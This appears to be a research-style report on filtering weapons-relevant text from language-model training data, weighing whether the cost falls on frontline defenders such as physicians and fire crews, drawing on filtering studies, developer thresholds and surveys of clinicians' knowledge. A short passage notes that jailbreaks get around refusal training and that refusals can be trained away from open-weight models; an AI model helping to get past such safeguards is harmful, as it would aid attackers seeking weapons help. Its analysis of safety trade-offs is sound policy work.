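# Who loses when AI models lack hazard knowledge: specialists and frontline defenders compared

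## Hazard filtering and the argument about who pays for it

Hazard filtering means removing text about weapons-relevant subjects, such as dangerous pathogens and poison gases, from a language model's training data before training starts. The aim is a model that cannot help an unskilled attacker because it never learned what the attacker needs to know. Some of the same text is also useful to a physician facing an unexplained poisoning, a fire crew cleaning up after a leak, or a student learning how a toxin works. According to one objection, these people lose the most from hazard filtering because they know little about the hazard themselves, while virologists and toxicologists hardly notice it.

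Evidence on the objection comes mostly from biology and medicine. Very little of it comes from tests in which defenders used a filtered model, so anyone who accepts or rejects the objection must rely heavily on indirect measurements, such as models' scores on exam questions or doctors' diagnoses with the help of unfiltered models.

### How text becomes knowledge, and how a filter keeps it out

A language model starts as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, with random values. In pretraining, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of one), and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more likely. The model learns facts this way because it cannot get good at predicting thousands of passages about influenza unless its parameters encode a lot about influenza. It can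 then answer questions on the subject. If the text on a subject is missing, the model cannot answer most questions about it, except those it can work out from related subjects.

Filtering removes hazardous text from the data before a model is trained on it. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A classifier (here a small model that sorts documents) scored every document for harmfulness. The researchers discarded everything above a chosen threshold, then trained a new model from scratch on the rest. A lower threshold catches more hazardous text but also removes more ordinary biology and chemistry. The team preferred filtering to "unlearning", which means removing knowledge from a finished model, because unlearning tends to leave some of the knowledge behind or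 damage other abilities.

*Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by the non-profit research group EleutherAI with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, used a first pass that took less computation, checking documents against a list of about 6,000 terms that seldom occur outside discussions of biological risk. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about nine in ten, went directly into the training data. In the two-stage version of the filter, a classifier then judged the rest. The best of these filters brought models close to random guessing on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Like Anthropic's test, this one measured what a model could answer, and neither team tested filtered models with people using them for their work.

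It is hard to tell how much commercial developers filter. EleutherAI noted in 2025 that some report doing it, citing OpenAI's GPT-OSS, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter). None had published its method, how much text it removed or how the filtering affected the model.

*Hazard knowledge* is knowledge of how to make, obtain, handle or spread dangerous agents. *Protective knowledge* is knowledge of how to recognise, treat, contain or clean up after them. Much text is *dual-use*, meaning that it serves protection or research as well as harm. A filter sorts documents with no information about the reader's purpose, so it must either keep or drop a page on how quickly a nerve agent passes through clothing, even though the page is useful to both a poisoner and a paramedic. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that information about generic scientific capabilities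 can help both malicious and benign users, and they call it an open question how precisely anyone can target the harmful part.

### Safeguards that leave the knowledge in place

The better-known safeguards work on a model that has already learned the material. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. A user can still get the answer with a jailbreak, a wording that gets around the refusal, and someone who has the model's parameters can train the refusals away. According to EleutherAI, people sometimes do this by accident while adapting an open-weight model for a harmless purpose.

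A *classifier safeguard* is a separate AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks or reroutes some of them. It works while people are using the model, unlike the classifier that sorts training documents. In a design that Anthropic (2026) describes, one classifier checks the user's prompt, and another scores the answer token by token as the model produces it, so the system can step in before the answer is complete. Slower monitoring runs behind these two.

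SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how separate such safeguards are from the model's underlying knowledge. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received several configurations of the same underlying model, OpenAI's newest flagship, before its release in November 2026. One had all the production safeguards. Another had the biological classifiers switched off, and a third, which OpenAI did not release, had neither the classifiers nor the model's own biological safeguards.

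A provider can switch off a classifier safeguard for one customer and leave it on for everyone else. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, provides for such exemptions for trusted users. Knowledge filtered out of the training data can't be restored for one user in this way. The provider would have to train a second model or supply the missing text with the question. Supplying the text seems to work. EleutherAI found that filtered models answered almost as well as unfiltered ones when the relevant passage was in the prompt, and it suggested databases of dual-use text that only trusted users could open. *Verified access*, the release of a less restricted model only to users whose identity or institution the provider has checked, already exists for some biodefence work. One example is the programme for vetted developers and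 US government partners described in OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. A physician on a night shift is unlikely to have such access, which is one reason the objection to filtering has some force.

### The novice in the developers' policies

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards. Each company's first threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns people without specialist training. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 8, 2026, this threshold covers AI systems that can significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025)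 sets its "High" threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "'novice' actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background)" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats.

OpenAI's wording is from April 2025 and may not last. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it. The biology pages of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still used the High and Critical levels in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's finding that both new models meet the High threshold for biology and chemistry. By OpenAI's own assessment, the models it now sells could give a novice this kind of help if the safeguards failed.

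Anthropic explained its focus on novices in an earlier version of its policy, which also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Helping novices could greatly increase the number of people able to do such damage, and the company saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". The first claim follows from simple arithmetic, since few people can already work with a dangerous virus, while at least tens of millions have a science degree. The objection is to the second claim. If the model that would help a biology graduate with bad intentions would also help a physician who has never seen a case of anthrax, the help to the physician is at least one possible offset, and a filter might remove it.

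The usual measure of such help is *uplift*, meaning how much better a person does a task with AI than with the internet and other ordinary sources alone. The worry about "novice uplift" reached the general press in June 2025, when SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors to its o3 model to reach the high-risk level. Uplift depends on the baseline, and OpenAI compares a novice who has a model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before capable chatbots were in general use. That baseline seems wrong for measuring a defender's loss. If one developer filters one model, a physician can still use whatever is available today, including colleagues, a poison-control line and other companies' unfiltered models. An attacker can use those other models too. Measuring the attacker's gain against 2021 and the defender's loss against today therefore makes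 filtering look better than it is.

The threshold is vague in another respect. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, complains that a reader cannot tell whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* admits that the company's judgements here rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would get to a working weapon. The same vagueness affects any claim about defenders. If the unfiltered model would have helped one in a hundred general physicians, it is unclear whether the filter harms them as a group.

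Other thresholds concern skilled actors. In March 2025 Anthropic added one for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. Its current policy has a threshold for novel weapons, which the company revised in May 2026. It covers models that a well-resourced team (the policy's example has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes) could use to design and deploy a new agent without recruiting one of the few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. OpenAI reserves its "Critical" level for a model that can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or that can complete every step of making a biological threat through connected equipment, without human intervention.

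These thresholds complicate the objection, which is based on the assumption that the attacker is a novice. A filter meant to hinder a team of recent PhDs would have to remove some of the material that specialists use, and they might notice the loss after all.

### Specialists, frontline defenders and students

A *specialist* is someone who works daily on the hazard in question, such as a virologist, a toxicologist or a biodefence researcher. Suppose a virologist has to judge whether a mutation in a newly sampled virus will make an existing drug less effective. She may well ask a model, but she also has the literature, the sample and colleagues who know the virus.

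A *frontline defender*, such as a general physician, a small fire department or a local health officer, may be the first to meet the hazard and have no training in it. Suppose a physician in a small-town emergency department admits five people within an hour, all sweating and short of breath, with pinpoint pupils. He has to suspect a nerve agent or a pesticide, keep the staff away from contaminated clothing and start treatment before any laboratory can identify the substance.

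Students know about as much about the hazard as frontline defenders do, and people who raise the objection often group the two together, but students have more time and help. A student writing coursework on how botulinum toxin paralyses muscles has weeks, a library and a supervisor. If a filtered model gives her a thin answer, she has to do some extra reading, or perhaps takes longer to become a specialist.

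A *novice*, in the broad sense, is anyone with little or no training in the subject, whatever their intentions. The developers use the word more narrowly, for someone with at least a basic technical background, often a science degree. "The same level of skill" therefore describes frontline defenders only loosely. A physician has studied far more medicine than a chemistry graduate but has probably done less laboratory work, and a volunteer firefighter may have no scientific training at all. The phrase fits best when it refers to familiarity with weapons agents, which nearly everybody lacks.

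### The argument in five steps

Nobody seems to have published the objection as a complete argument. Put together from its parts, it runs like this:

1. Specialists already hold the hazard knowledge and protective knowledge they need, or can reach it.
2. Frontline defenders do not hold it, and often cannot reach it in time.
3. AI help benefits less skilled people most.
4. Hazard filtering removes from the model what frontline defenders would have needed.
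5. So the loss from hazard filtering falls on people with the same level of skill as the attacker whom developers fear.

Others have already made several parts of the argument. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both distinguish people with expertise from people without it. OpenAI defines the biological capability it tracks partly as expanding access to expert knowledge, and Anthropic treats scarce human expertise as the main barrier to novel weapons. Both companies are writing about attackers, so applying the distinction to defenders is an inference.

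OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* was an early attempt to measure whether AI helps the less skilled most. Biology experts and students worked on tasks related to creating a biological threat, and GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. Because these were attackers' tasks, even a clear result would have been little evidence about whether AI helps people diagnose a patient. Chen and colleagues and EleutherAI both acknowledge that the dual-use text removed by filtering has legitimate uses, but none of them says that the loss falls on frontline defenders.

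The conclusion also does not quite follow from the premises. Filtering takes away the uplift the model would have given a user, and a user who lacks hazard knowledge may not have gained any. A physician who would never have consulted the model loses nothing, and one who would have misread its answer may lose nothing as well. The objection therefore depends heavily on the claim that AI helps less skilled users most. This is a claim about the *skill gradient*, the way the benefit of AI help changes with the user's own skill. If the benefit falls as skill rises, the objection is well supported. If it rises with skill, perhaps because a virologist asks sharper questions and catches the model's errors, the virologist could lose more than the physician despite knowing far more to begin with.

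The claim about what filtering removes is doubtful for a different reason. The attacker and the physician may have equally little training, but they need different information. The attacker has to produce an agent and spread it, while the physician has to recognise and treat its effects, which is mostly ordinary medicine. A filter that removed production methods but kept symptoms and antidotes would hinder the attacker and not the physician. The objection holds only if real filters can't make that separation, which is an empirical question.

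But if filters do fail at it, the objection is harder for developers to address than a general complaint about lost usefulness, because they could not tune the filter to stop novices and spare everyone else. The people they most wanted to spare would be novices too.

### What "falls hardest" could mean

"The loss falls hardest on frontline defenders" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

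It could mean that frontline defenders lose the most per case, in that filtering worsens the outcome more when a physician asks the model about a hazard than when a toxicologist asks a question of her own. Premises 3 and 4 are about this loss per case.

Or it could mean that they suffer the largest total loss as a group. That depends on how often each group asks:

total loss = number of occasions on which the group would consult the model × average loss per occasion

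Some invented numbers show how much these readings can differ. Suppose 2,000 specialists each ask a model 100 relevant questions a year, and filtering spoils one answer in 50. That makes 4,000 spoiled answers a year. Suppose also that a million general physicians each ask one relevant question every 20 years, and filtering spoils one answer in 20. That makes 2,500 a year. The physicians are worse off per question, but the specialists are worse off in total. Different guesses could reverse the totals, and so could weighting the answers by their consequences, since missing the first case of a contagious disease does far more harm than wasting a virologist's afternoon. The argument has no premise about how often anyone asks or how much harm a spoiled answer does, so it cannot establish who loses more in total without further evidence.

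The last reading is that frontline defenders are least able to replace what they lose. Premises 1 and 2 bear on this, but the answer depends on the institutions around a person as well as on what that person knows. A physician who can phone a poison-control centre may replace a missing answer in minutes, while a specialist at a poorly funded laboratory, with no journal subscriptions and no standing with an American AI company, may not replace it at all. The unskilled also have particular difficulty realising that something is missing, which they must do before they can look for a substitute. For example, a physician who does not suspect a nerve agent has no reason to call anyone about it.

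## What generalists and specialists know without AI

The argument's first two premises are that specialists have the knowledge they need or can get it, and that frontline defenders lack it and often cannot get it in time. Researchers have tested frontline defenders fairly often, usually with written questions about anthrax, smallpox and similar diseases. They have hardly tested specialists, so the premise about specialists rests mostly on common sense.

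### A test of 631 physicians

The best test of whether ordinary physicians can recognise these diseases is more than twenty years old. Between July 2003 and June 2004, Cosgrove, Perl and colleagues tested 631 physicians at 30 American residency programmes, where new doctors train in internal medicine (*Ability of physicians to diagnose and manage illness*, 2005). The online test had 16 descriptions of patients, some with smallpox, anthrax, botulism or plague and others with a more common illness that looks similar. *Recognition and Management of Bioterrorism Infections*, a guide for family physicians by O'Brien, Higdon and Halverson, explains that doctors have to tell anthrax from influenza and smallpox from chickenpox.

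| Disease | Correct diagnosis | Correct management |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 70.5% | 17.0% |
| Smallpox | 50.7% | 14.6% |
| Botulism | 49.6% | 60.2% |
| Plague | 16.3% | 9.7% |
| Average | 46.8% | 25.4% |

Physicians who recognised a disease did not always know how to manage it. Most recognised anthrax, probably because of the publicity after the 2001 postal attacks, but only about one in six managed it correctly. More than 90% knew that a patient with botulism needs antitoxin quickly, but 31.4% wrongly added antibiotics, according to CIDRAP News' *Physicians falter on test of bioterrorism awareness* (2005). Another 42.6% mistook a chickenpox rash for smallpox, which could set off a public-health emergency over a childhood illness.

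The physicians knew they were taking a bioterrorism module, although the researchers had told them that any case might have a natural cause. The test therefore measured whether doctors can tell these diseases apart after a hint that emergency departments don't get. A busy doctor who is not expecting plague would probably do worse than 16%. The hint may also explain some of the false smallpox diagnoses.

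Nearly all the participants were residents. First-, second- and third-year residents scored about the same, so they seem to have learned little about these diseases from general hospital work. The attending physicians, who had finished their training, did better, scoring 50.0% overall against 36.9% for residents. They are closer to the small-town physician in the objection, but there were only 30 of them, and they still got half the answers wrong.

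Nobody seems to have repeated this test on American physicians or run a similar one in Britain. Physicians may know more now because of the pandemic, or less because the anthrax letters are further in the past. A recent test with similar material included only AI models. In December 2025, Richard Armitage gave four commercial models 18 case descriptions and asked for five possible diagnoses of each, in order of likelihood. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro put the right diagnosis first every time, and ChatGPT 5.1 and Grok 4.1 did so in 16 cases. Five of the cases were anthrax, botulism, plague, smallpox and viral haemorrhagic fever, and the lowest score on those was three out of five.

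The models' cases were tidy and differed from the ones the physicians had seen, so the two scores can't be compared directly. But the models did well on a kind of question that physicians often got wrong, so physicians could lose something if a developer removed that ability. It takes clinical trials to show whether physicians improve when they have a model to consult.

### Emergency staff

Emergency physicians see more unusual cases than most doctors, but the limited evidence does not suggest that they know much more about hazards such as smallpox. *The role of doctors in bioterrorism response*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a 2005 study in which 52 emergency physicians in Washington, DC, averaged 59% on questions about smallpox. One of the facts they knew least well was that the rash typically starts in the mouth.

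Nofal, AlFayyad and colleagues (2021) found worse results in a larger and newer survey, *Knowledge and preparedness of healthcare providers towards bioterrorism*. They questioned 1,030 people at three large hospitals in Riyadh, most of them emergency physicians, nurses and ambulance staff. Respondents averaged 4.92 on 12 multiple-choice questions, where blind guessing would have earned about three. Fewer than half could say how a smallpox rash differs from chickenpox. An earlier group had averaged about 8.4 on the same questions, so knowledge varies a lot between groups.

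Some of the missing knowledge was procedural. Only 26.2% knew that hospital policy required a phone call to the Ministry of Health as soon as a physician had a provisional diagnosis of anthrax or smallpox. A general-purpose AI model probably couldn't provide a hospital's own reporting rules, whether or not its developer had filtered the training data.

Recent evidence on chemical weapons is thin. For *Chemical, biological and nerve gas attacks* (2025), Castellheim, Persson and colleagues sent questionnaires to about 850 frontline staff and medical students in western Sweden, and 139 replied. The questions on nerve agents went to students and to anaesthetists, who in Sweden also treat patients before they reach hospital. The 59 people who answered these questions, more than a third of them senior consultants, got about a quarter right. They did about as well on treatment as someone guessing.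 Physicians scored only six to eight percentage points higher than students, which gives some support to grouping students with frontline defenders. The results also suggest that a physician whose five patients were sweating and had pinpoint pupils could not count on a senior colleague to know what to do.

*Differences in the Awareness and Knowledge of Radiological and Nuclear Events* (Ochiai, Oka and colleagues, 2022) reports answers that 774 trainees for Japan's disaster medical teams gave between 2014 and 2016. About half knew what decontamination badly injured or burned patients need after a nuclear detonation. Very few chose the right protective equipment, and the wrong answers tended towards too much caution. People who make this mistake might well recognise the hazard but delay or withhold treatment because they overestimate the danger to themselves.

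Physicians seem to do much better with infections they still see occasionally. Chen, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *Physician Knowledge, Attitudes, and Practices Regarding Viral Exanthem Diagnosis*, asked Florida physicians to recognise measles, rubella and roseola (a common childhood rash) and to answer questions about reporting cases. The average score was 78.5%. The questions may have been easier, and only 162 physicians replied, although the researchers had collected about 2,800 email addresses. Still, the result fits the idea that physicians know the diseases they see in practice.

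### Fire crews and local health departments

Comparable exam scores for fire crews are hard to find. The available data mostly counts who has had formal training, which is only a rough guide to what people know. According to the *US Fire Service Needs Fact Sheet*, 65% of American departments in 2010 had not formally trained everyone who responds to hazardous-materials incidents, down from 73% in 2001. One untrained responder puts a department in that count, so the figure is a poor guide to the average firefighter.

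Later surveys by the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), an American standards body, do not suggest the problem has gone away. NFPA's *Fourth Needs Assessment of the U.S. Fire Service* (2016) concluded that in nearly every area, the smaller the community, the greater the need. In the next survey, departments reported untrained people in every type of response it covered, according to NFPA Journal (2022). But researchers also know the least about small departments. The *Needs Assessment of US Fire Service* (2021) gives a response rate of 7% for departments protecting fewer than 2,500 people, compared with 39% for those protecting at least half a million.

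The *2024 Preparedness Profile Study* (Garofalini, Perkins and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 486 local health departments in the United States about their own preparedness. Such self-reports are weaker evidence than a test. Among departments serving fewer than 50,000 people, 45% had a preparedness coordinator who spent less than a quarter of their time on preparedness. Among those serving at least 500,000, 85% had a full-time coordinator. Small departments therefore often have no one who works on emergencies every day, let alone on one particular hazard.

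These officials can ask for help, however. In a summary of the same survey, the National Association of County and City Health Officials, or NACCHO (2026), reports that 95% of departments had strong partnerships with infectious-disease organisations and 88% with state health agencies. This is evidence against the part of premise 2 about reaching knowledge in time, at least for infections, because a local officer who can ring a state epidemiologist doesn't need to know much about plague. The survey did not test how quickly these partners answer calls at night. Its results are also less reassuring about weapons, since the share of departments reporting increased participation in planning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear events rose only from 16% to 26% between 2022 and 2024.

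### The missing comparison with specialists

Showing that specialists know more than generalists would require asking both groups the same questions. Cosgrove and colleagues had no group of specialists, and no later study seems to have made the comparison. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reviewed 16 studies of nurses, physicians, dentists, pharmacists and ambulance crews in *Knowledge, attitudes, and practices associated with bioterrorism preparedness in healthcare workers*. They list no group of virologists, toxicologists or biodefence researchers, partly because they looked only for studies of healthcare workers.

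The nearest thing to a comparison comes from Riyadh, and it goes against the premise that specialists know more. In a study by Nofal and colleagues, 32 people from poison-control centres and clinical laboratories whose work involves bioterrorism events scored below the physicians and nurses on the 12 multiple-choice questions. In Florida, paediatricians, who presumably see the most childhood rashes, averaged 82.7% against 73.3% for family physicians, but the specialties did not differ significantly on the diagnostic questions alone. The Florida researchers also sought out infectious-disease physicians, but generally counted those who replied under internal medicine, so their scores cannot be separated out.

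Thirty-two people are too few to support a firm conclusion. The laboratory staff probably did badly because many of the Riyadh questions were about bedside signs and hospital rules. That is a difficulty for premise 1, since someone who identifies anthrax in samples may never have examined a patient with it. Virologists have taken tests in their own field, but those tests cover laboratory work and don't show who would recognise plague in a feverish patient.

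So premise 1 is true almost by definition within a specialist's own subject, but doubtful just outside it. A plague researcher with a question about nerve agents is in much the same position as a family physician, except that she reads the literature more easily and probably knows whom to ask. If a developer filters out text about every hazard, she loses the model's help with those she does not work on. Most specialists therefore belong to both of the objection's groups, specialists and frontline defenders, depending on the question.

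### Whether a short course would do instead

After the first test, the residents and attending physicians took an online course on the four diseases and then a second test with different questions. They averaged 79.0% on diagnosis and 79.1% on management, making about 60% fewer errors in diagnosis and 72% fewer in management than on the first test. A developer who filters hazard knowledge out of its models can reply that physicians lack training, which hospitals can provide without making any model more useful to an attacker. A course also has one advantage over a model, because a physician who has taken it may think of plague without consulting anything.

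This reply has some merit, but the evidence comes from a before-and-after comparison with no untrained control group. The physicians took the second test after finishing the course, and the researchers reported no later test to show how much they remembered. Only about a quarter of the 2,407 physicians invited took part. A course can replace a model only for people who take it, and only for the hazards it covers, which here were four diseases and no chemicals.

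Training people has been slow. In Riyadh, 79.4% of staff had no training in bioterrorism preparedness. Only about a fifth said they had no interest in the subject, while more than half did not know where to get training. The International Association of Fire Chiefs consulted more than 300 people in 45 states about railway accidents for its *Hazardous Materials Safety, Training and Capability Gap Analysis and Needs Assessment Report*. American responders described similar obstacles, including limited funding and not knowing what training was available. Trained people also leave. In 2015, two-thirds of local health departments had a preparedness coordinator with more than five years' experience, but by 2024 only 51% did.

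Physicians may also forget what they learned. No study seems to have followed them for years after a course like this one, so the evidence is indirect. Almost nobody gets to practise what they learned about these diseases. O'Brien and colleagues put plague at 10 to 15 American cases a year and the last reported case of smallpox in 1977. In *Knowledge-attitude and practice of Anthrax and brucellosis*, a survey that included 51 health workers in Ethiopia, only the health workers who had met cases of the two diseases could describe the symptoms. This seems to strongly support the importance of practice, though the causation may partly run the other way, since a nurse who does not know the symptoms of anthrax will not realise that she has met a case.

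The Riyadh results are no clearer. Staff with previous training scored higher, but the researchers did not report how long ago the training took place, and people who seek out training may have known more to begin with. On a separate set of true-or-false questions, staff with up to ten years' experience did better than longer-serving colleagues. We would expect this if knowledge fades, but older staff also did better than younger ones.

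If physicians do forget what they learned within a year or two, hospitals would have to repeat the course regularly for diseases that most of their physicians will never see. A model doesn't need refresher courses, and a physician can consult it without already suspecting the right disease. Armitage gave the models only a description of the patient and asked for possible causes. But the physician still has to decide to ask, and early anthrax looks enough like influenza that many would see no reason to.

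## Whether AI helps the less skilled most

Premise 3 of the objection is that AI help benefits less skilled people most, so a physician should gain more from asking a model than a toxicologist would. Nobody seems to have tested this with defenders and weapons agents. Researchers have tested it with call-centre staff, consultants, small-business owners, clinicians and students, all using unfiltered models, and measured outcomes such as problems solved per hour, profits or diagnostic errors. These trials support the premise only if the benefit varies with skill in a similar way for anthrax and nerve agents.

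### Why the gradient could run either way

Specialists gain less from a model's knowledge because they already have most of what it can supply to a novice. But skilled users are also better at asking questions and judging answers, which increases their benefit. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) calls this ability "AI Interaction Competence" and treats it as a form of human capital that determines who benefits from AI.

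A simple formula shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a question has one right answer, and let

- *b* be the chance that the user gets it right alone,
- *q* the chance that the model gets it right, given how the user asks,
- *a* the chance that a user who was wrong adopts the model's right answer,
- *e* the chance that a user who was right switches to the model's wrong answer.

If these chances are independent, the model raises the user's chance of being right by

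gain = (1 − *b*) × *q* × *a* − *b* × (1 − *q*) × *e*

In an example with invented numbers, a toxicologist is right 90% of the time on her own, and she asks well enough to get a right answer from the model 90% of the time. She accepts 90% of useful corrections and 10% of bad ones, so she gains about 7 percentage points. A general physician is right 20% of the time, gets a right answer from the model 80% of the time and accepts half of its suggestions, good or bad. He gains 30 points, so premise 3 holds easily. But if he consults the model in only one such case in five, his average gain drops to 6 points, slightly less than the toxicologist's. The premise therefore depends on how little unskilled people know and on how often they ask for help and take it.

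### Customer support and consulting

The best-known evidence for premise 3 comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support agents at a firm that sells business software. The firm introduced an AI assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, followed each customer chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

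On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth, judged by their earlier speed, success rate and customer ratings, resolved 36% more. The most skilled fifth showed no significant change in output, and their success rate and customer ratings fell slightly. The researchers think the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents, who therefore had little to learn from it. They found no strong sign that the weak agents had simply recovered from a bad spell.

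This setting suited novices because the assistant offered suggestions without waiting for agents to ask the right question. Weak and strong agents therefore had much the same *q* in the formula. Agents followed 38% of suggestions on average. Those who followed the most at the start gained about 25%, compared with 10% for those who followed the fewest.

The most useful result for premise 3 is that the assistant shortened chats most when the problem was moderately rare. Those chats became 14% shorter, compared with about 10% for the most common problems and 11% for the rarest tenth of chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that agents already knew how to handle common problems, while the assistant had too few training examples of the rarest ones. When it had too little training data on a subject, it made no suggestion. Hazard filtering would deliberately create the same shortage of data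 on weapons-related subjects.

The researchers also compared problems that were equally common overall but more or less familiar to the individual agent. The assistant cut chat time by 15% for the problems an agent had met least and by 10% for those the agent had met most. This comparison is closer to premise 3 than a ranking of good and bad agents, because a plague researcher with a question about nerve agents is also a skilled person facing an unfamiliar problem. The difference is fairly small, though, and a rare problem in a call centre is something like a question about an international tax treaty, which a colleague has probably answered before.

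*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, gives weaker support. AI help improved agents' conversations with customers but did not solve more of the customers' problems, and it disrupted the work of the best agents. A gap between good and bad workers can narrow because the good ones get worse, which would do little to help a defender who needed the right answer.

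Consultants make a useful comparison because their work is more varied. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Each did a first task without AI and was then randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to prompt it. About half had to develop a new shoe and plan its launch, answering up to 18 questions. Graders scored the answers of those with GPT-4 about 30% higher than the control group's.

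Consultants who scored below average on the first task improved by 43% with AI, and those who scored above average improved by 17%. The difference probably overstates how much more the less skilled gained, because both figures compare people's scores with AI to their own earlier scores without it. Someone who does badly on one task will tend to do better on the next, with or without AI. The first task was also a poor guide to skill. A consultant who scored one point higher on it scored only about 0.17 points higher on the second, so many of the low scorers may have just done badly on that task rather than been less skilled.

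The other consultants got a business case that the researchers had designed for GPT-4 to get wrong. The right recommendation depended on details in interview notes, though the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything necessary. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got it right, compared with 70.6% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who used GPT-4 and had training. Graders who did not know the right answer found the AI users' recommendations clearer and more persuasive, even when they were wrong.

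This was a single task, chosen because the model failed at it, so it can't show how often such failures happen. But many participants accepted a bad answer even though they were highly educated and doing their own kind of work. A physician reading a confident but wrong explanation of an unfamiliar poisoning would have less to check it against than they did.

### When users have to choose among suggestions

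The clearest evidence against premise 3 comes from small businesses in Kenya. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 640 owners of businesses such as poultry farms, fast-food stands and internet cafés. A randomly chosen half got a GPT-4 assistant through WhatsApp. The others got business-training guides, which almost none of them mentioned using. The researchers surveyed the owners about revenues and profits three times before the experiment and four times in the two months after it began.

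On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. Owners whose businesses had been performing below the median did about 8% worse with it than similar owners without it, while those above the median did about 15% better. In the journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the loss among low performers is nearly 10%. The gain among high performers is less certain than the loss, but the difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

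The researchers then looked for the cause in the messages. Struggling and successful owners asked about as many questions, on similar subjects, and got similar advice. A computer program that read an owner's questions could not guess better than chance which group the owner belonged to. The groups differed in what they did with the advice. The average user received about two dozen suggestions, and struggling owners tended to pick generic ones. About 51% of struggling owners with the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising among their recent changes, compared with about 39% of those without it. Successful owners more often described changes that fitted their own business, such as another source of power during blackouts.

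Skilled users in this trial were better at judging answers but did not ask better questions. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School, "You need expertise as a complement to AI access," and mentioned some evidence that human coaches can make up for a lack of it.

The result is relevant to medicine because physicians have to diagnose a patient before they treat him. Treatment itself can be unlike business advice. Nerve-agent poisoning has a standard treatment, while the shop owners' questions had no agreed right answer and the assistant had only what the owner typed. But a model asked about a puzzling patient usually gives several possible diagnoses, and the models in Armitage's test listed five for each case. A physician who sees influenza, pneumonia and anthrax on the same list has to choose, much as the shop owners did, and may well choose the familiar one. Unlike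 them, he can often order a test or phone somebody.

### Clinicians

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), the largest study in this report of AI help in ordinary medical care, also comes from Kenya. It covers 39,849 patient visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. The clinics' staff are mainly clinical officers, generalists who see patients of every age with every kind of complaint. They train for three years and then do a year's supervised internship, which is less training than physicians get.

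About half of the 106 clinicians got a tool called AI Consult, which used GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the clinician filled it in. A green mark meant no concern, yellow meant the clinician could read a comment, and red meant the clinician had to read a warning before continuing. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The share of patients who said they felt no better did not differ significantly (3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other). Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which had an interest in a good result.

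The study shows that clinicians with fairly little training can gain from AI, but it had no specialist group, so we can't conclude that they gain more than specialists do. We also can't infer from a drop in errors across thousands of ordinary visits whether the tool would catch a first case of anthrax.

Its design matters more to the objection than its average result. In an earlier version of AI Consult, clinicians had to click a button for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits, so Penda made the tool run automatically in the background. A tool like that also checks the work of a physician who suspects nothing unusual. If hospitals adopt such tools widely, frontline defenders will consult models about hazards more often without meaning to, and premise 3 will become more plausible. The loss from filtering would also grow, because the background check would lack the same knowledge.

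Physicians who have to question the model themselves have done less well. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual references. The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Much of the model's knowledge did not reach the physicians' answers, so in the formula *q* was high but *a* was apparently low.

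The researchers suggested that physicians had written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or rejected correct suggestions that contradicted it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the trial tested none of these explanations. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that the participants were 26 attending physicians and 24 residents. These groups are too small to compare reliably how much each gained. All the participants worked in family, internal or emergency medicine, so this trial had no specialist group either.

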